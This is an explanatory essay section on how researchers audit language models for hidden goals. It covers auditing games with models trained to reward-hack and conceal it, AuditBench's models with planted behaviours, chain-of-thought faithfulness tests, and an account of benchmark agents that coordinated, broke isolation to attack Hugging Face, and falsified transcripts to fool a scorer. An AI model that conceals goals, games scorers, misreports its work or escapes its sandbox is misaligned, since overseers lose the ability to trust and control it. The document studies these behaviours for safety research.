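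Carro and Lagnado's experiments offer mixed evidence on whether presenting an AI as an agent shifts responsibility away from people. Participants' average rating of the user's blame fell from 87 when the user ordered the hacking to 50 when the AI chose it, while the AI's rose from 47 to 74. That shift may be entirely fair, because the user in the second case had asked for nothing illegal. When the researchers added the developer to the story, participants judged the developer an important cause and reduced the user's causal role, but not the AI's. Presenting the AI as an agent did not protect the developer in that experiment, but the story drew attention to the developer, which an agency score usually does not.

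## Auditors looking for a model's hidden goal

The researchers who rated the AutoGen applications could compare their scores only with one another's, because nobody had an independent record of how autonomous each application was. In an auditing game, researchers create an independent record by training a known goal into a model, then ask people who don't know the goal to find it.

### Four teams and one objective

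In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks and colleagues gave a language model the objective of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in ways the task's designers didn't intend. They also trained the model to conceal this objective, so that it couldn't be found just by asking the model. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what to look for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found the objective.

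The result shows that people can find a goal that a model's developers have trained it to hide. It is weaker evidence that they need to look inside the model to do so, because the teams with access to the model's internals also had access to its training data. A team with both might find the objective by studying the network's activity, or by reading the training data and working out what it would teach the model. Training data is evidence about a model's history, which is separate from both its behaviour and its present structure. In the case of the mouse that looks for yellow things, even a perfect probe would not have provided this kind of evidence.

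Four teams are also too few to separate the effect of access from the skill of the auditors. Suppose one of the four teams lacks some form of access and is the only one to fail. If access made no difference, the one failure would fall on that team by chance one time in four. If five teams had access and five did not, and only the five without it failed, the same calculation would give one time in 252. A better experiment would have several teams for each combination of access to internals and training data, including teams with only one of the two.

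Such an experiment would need many people, and no one could take part again after learning the model's hidden goal. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a later project in which AI agents replaced the human teams and investigated the same model. Agents can start afresh as often as needed, so researchers can compare many tools on many models.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

AuditBench is a set of such models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each to show one of 14 behaviours. These include flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

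The team planted each behaviour using either example conversations or 40,000 invented documents about a model with that behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess. Some models learned only to imitate evasive replies, while others also learned to avoid the confessions they had made earlier. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two ways of planting them and the two ways of discouraging confession produced 56 models.

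The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It investigated each model and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. Another language model judged whether any guess was right. The team ran the agent 16 times on every model with each set of tools.

The agent could always chat with the model, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. Three of the possible tools gave it other ways to get text from the model: writing the opening words of the model's reply, having the model write a user's next message, or giving the model plain text to continue outside any conversation. A model that has learned to hide its goal when acting as an assistant may reveal it when prompted in these ways. Each tool also had a version in which a second language model wrote many different prompts and collected the results.

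Five other tools used the model's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder broke the activity into features, as in the rhyming studies. The logit lens showed which words the model favoured at an intermediate layer, much as Sandmann and colleagues read off chess moves. An activation oracle, a language model trained to interpret another model's activity, described the activity in ordinary sentences. The other two tools altered the activity to make the model more honest or more likely to confess.

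| Extra tool | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with helper | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with helper | 53.2% |
| Opening words of the reply, with helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Conversations collected by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Pushing the activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

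### Whether internal tools beat questioning

On these models, the best questioning methods worked at least as well as internal tools. Compared with plain chat, an internal tool raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for the models that had learned from documents and had only imitated evasive replies. The rate hardly changed for the matching models trained on conversations, and it fell by 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points for the two groups with the stronger training against confession.

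These four changes average about zero. Much of the poor result comes from the honesty tool, which often made models admit to faults they didn't have and led the agent to follow false leads. The other four internal tools did about 3 points better than chat, by a rough calculation from the published averages.

One planted behaviour was scepticism about laws to regulate AI. In one model with this behaviour, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. With the sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance, the agent asked about AI policy and found the behaviour in 8 runs. An activation oracle raised this to 14, but two of the tools with a helper, which need no access to internals, raised it to 15. For the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers, no internal tool helped. Having the model write users' messages did help, because it produced messages from users who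 said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent could then test how the model treated such users.

The comparison wasn't equal, though. Without a helper, the three questioning tools were no better than chat, so the improvement came from the helper and not from the type of access. The agent could also tell the helper what to look for, whereas the autoencoder, the logit lens and the activation oracle read the model's activity only on 50 general questions. A behaviour that appears only in certain conversations might barely show up in that activity. An internal tool might do better if the agent could direct it at a suspicious topic.

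The most successful tool, which had the model continue plain text, may also have worked partly because of how the models were trained. With the helper, it succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned from documents. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour may well write something similar when given plain text to continue. If so, the tool recovers some of the training data, and AuditBench has a version of the problem that affected the four human teams. On the models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

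The results also depended on the auditor's ability. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that recognised the tests. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. In another case, the agent had summaries describing a model's growing enthusiasm during a conversation, and mistook this enthusiasm for a wish to please. A stronger agent might have made better use of the same evidence, so the success rates describe each tool as used by Haiku 4.5.

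Other studies cited by Sheshadri and colleagues give more support to examining a model's internals. In one, outputs alone were not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. In another, an agent that compared a model's activity before and after extra training identified the subject of that training more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. This method requires an earlier version of the model, which an outside auditor may not have. It may also work best on models with a narrow planted behaviour, because, as Sheshadri and colleagues warn, narrow training may leave clearer internal traces than a problem that develops gradually.

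Most of the 14 behaviours are also not goals in a demanding sense. A model that becomes more cheerful as a conversation goes on may not be pursuing any outcome. Another model is supposed to want users to become attached to it, but an auditing agent would succeed by noticing that the model steers conversations in that direction, whether it does so by habit or by weighing consequences. Because the test rewards correct descriptions of behaviour, it favours tools that produce more behaviour to describe. It doesn't test whether tools that examine a model's internals are better at showing goal-directed control.

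### What written reasoning leaves out

Many newer models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and auditors often read it to find out what a model is trying to do. A chain of thought is hard to classify as behavioural or internal evidence. The model produces the text, so it is behaviour, and the gaming problem applies because human writing is full of plausible reasons for doing things. But the model also draws on this text as it continues, so the text can be part of the process that leads to the answer.

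Researchers have tested how much a model's written reasoning contributes to its answer by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes and checking whether the answer changes. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, cites experiments of this kind on Claude models in which the effect varied considerably from task to task. Even when the reasoning does affect the answer, it may leave out other influences. Young therefore introduced known influences and measured how often models mentioned them.

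In the test, the researcher asks a model the same multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a statement that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it. The researcher then checks whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint. Young gave 498 questions to 12 open models and found 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer.

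The models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in between 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of these cases. Models were least likely to acknowledge hints that relied on consistency (35.5%) and those that relied on a user's or expert's opinion (53.9%). In a few cases, the model may have switched answers by chance and so had no influence to report.

These rates, from March 2026, are higher than the best-known figures from 2025, which were 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The increase doesn't show that models have become more open about their reasons. Young tested DeepSeek-R1 again and got 74.8%, and his *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* shows how much such figures depend on who or what does the checking. Three automatic judges examined the same 10,276 cases. The first looked only for certain phrases, such as a reference to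 the professor. The second added a panel of three language models to decide the cases the phrase search missed. The third was Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the model had treated the hint as a reason for its answer.

| Model | Phrase search | Phrase search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4% | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
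| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% |
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models according to the panel and seventh according to Claude. Much of the disagreement is over whether mentioning a hint counts as acknowledging reliance on it. A model might write that the professor favours B, then work through the chemistry and arrive at B. The phrase search would count this as an acknowledgement, but a stricter judge might say that the model presented the chemistry as its reason. For hints based on someone's opinion, the panel accepted 883 cases that Claude rejected, while Claude accepted only 2 that the panel rejected. Their agreement on these hints was barely better than chance (kappa = 0.06).

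An auditor looking for a goal needs the stricter standard, because the auditor must find out what influenced the model's behaviour, not just what it noticed. The auditor also needs to see the model's reasoning. Young searched for keywords and found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. He suggests that the models suppress what they have recognised, though the hint may also be left out simply because final answers are short.

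Young reports that in the 2025 study of Claude and DeepSeek-R1, training by reward taught models to exploit hints more often, but they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. This is worrying for anyone looking for reward hacking, because a model can steadily pursue reward while its reasoning gives no sign of it. If a goal doesn't appear in a model's reasoning, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't have it.

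Auditors have more reason to trust written reasoning on long, difficult tasks. A hint can change a model's answer to a multiple-choice question without the model mentioning it, but a model that has to work through many steps may need to write them down. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the most advanced models relied on reasoning in ordinary language for hard tasks, which makes it more likely that people can monitor them by reading it. However, a model may write down every step without stating its reason for pursuing the result.

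### Why agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, investigators had to infer a motive that nobody had planted. OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems in which an agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

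Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, concluded that the attack seemed to be motivated mainly by a wish to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

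To judge motive, they took 100 agents that had joined the attack in the hour when recruitment peaked, and had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, label every reason for joining that it found in each agent's reasoning. It labelled 97 agents as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or in records of other attempts, so at least 86 had both labels. When it had to pick each agent's main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

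METR reports that the investigators had no time to check the labels closely and that the two main motives were often hard to tell apart. An agent might want to see other agents' attempts either to copy a solution or to learn how the scorer had treated them. Some agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and just hoped to find something useful. The rater, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. The ranking of models in Young's study changed with the judge, and without a second rater we can't tell whether the 60–30 split would change too.

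The agents' circumstances support METR's reading. Many of them knew or suspected that their tasks were impossible by the permitted method. They had found a way to work out the flags without solving the tasks, but they had read that the scorer would check how they got the flag, so they thought they needed to fool it. An agent that wanted only the flag would have had no reason to continue. This resembles an outcome-devaluation test, because the agents carried on in search of something else when the flag alone was no longer worth pursuing.

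The argument isn't conclusive, because a genuine solution would also have satisfied the scorer, and agents that still hoped one existed had reason to look for it. But agents that were sure their task was impossible were more plausibly looking for information about the scorer.

The agents were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so they could have passed without attacking anyone. Their behaviour makes sense only given this false belief, much like the grid agent's move towards a misplaced goal. The evidence for the agents' belief is stronger than a probe's reading, because they wrote it down repeatedly and organised days of work around it.

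Some agents also falsified parts of their own transcripts. METR found signs of this in about 7% of the transcripts, but the cases it found were small and obvious tests. The agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer and didn't seem to be trying to alter their written reasoning, so in this case the reasoning was probably more reliable than parts of the record of their actions.

Other published accounts agree that the agents were trying to pass the test by cheating, but some put more emphasis on the search for solutions. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes Hugging Face, which inferred that the agents were trying to cheat and that they thought the site might host reference solutions. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the agents were trying to solve their tasks and inferred that Hugging Face might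 have relevant models, datasets and solutions.

OpenAI's shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), is closer to METR's. It describes attempts to look up solutions online as "a primary driver" of the incident, but also reports that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding the right flag because of what they believed about the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, agrees with METR that learning how the scorer worked was the most common reason for joining. He was one of the three investigators, so this summarizes METR's finding rather than separately confirming it. OpenAI's analysis also drew on the investigators' work.

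The accounts differ mainly in how specifically they describe the goal, since finding a solution and fooling the scorer were both ways to pass. The difference still matters for predicting what such agents would do next. If they mainly wanted solutions, removing the impossible tasks might have prevented most of the trouble. If they mainly wanted to understand the scorer, telling them truthfully that it checked only the flag might have led them to submit the flag and stop.

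Researchers could test this by rerunning the agents in a sealed copy of the environment and telling some of them the scoring rule. No published account describes such an experiment or uses the models' internal activity to identify the motive. METR couldn't query the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. GPT-5.6 Sol is still available, but it might have joined the attack for different reasons.
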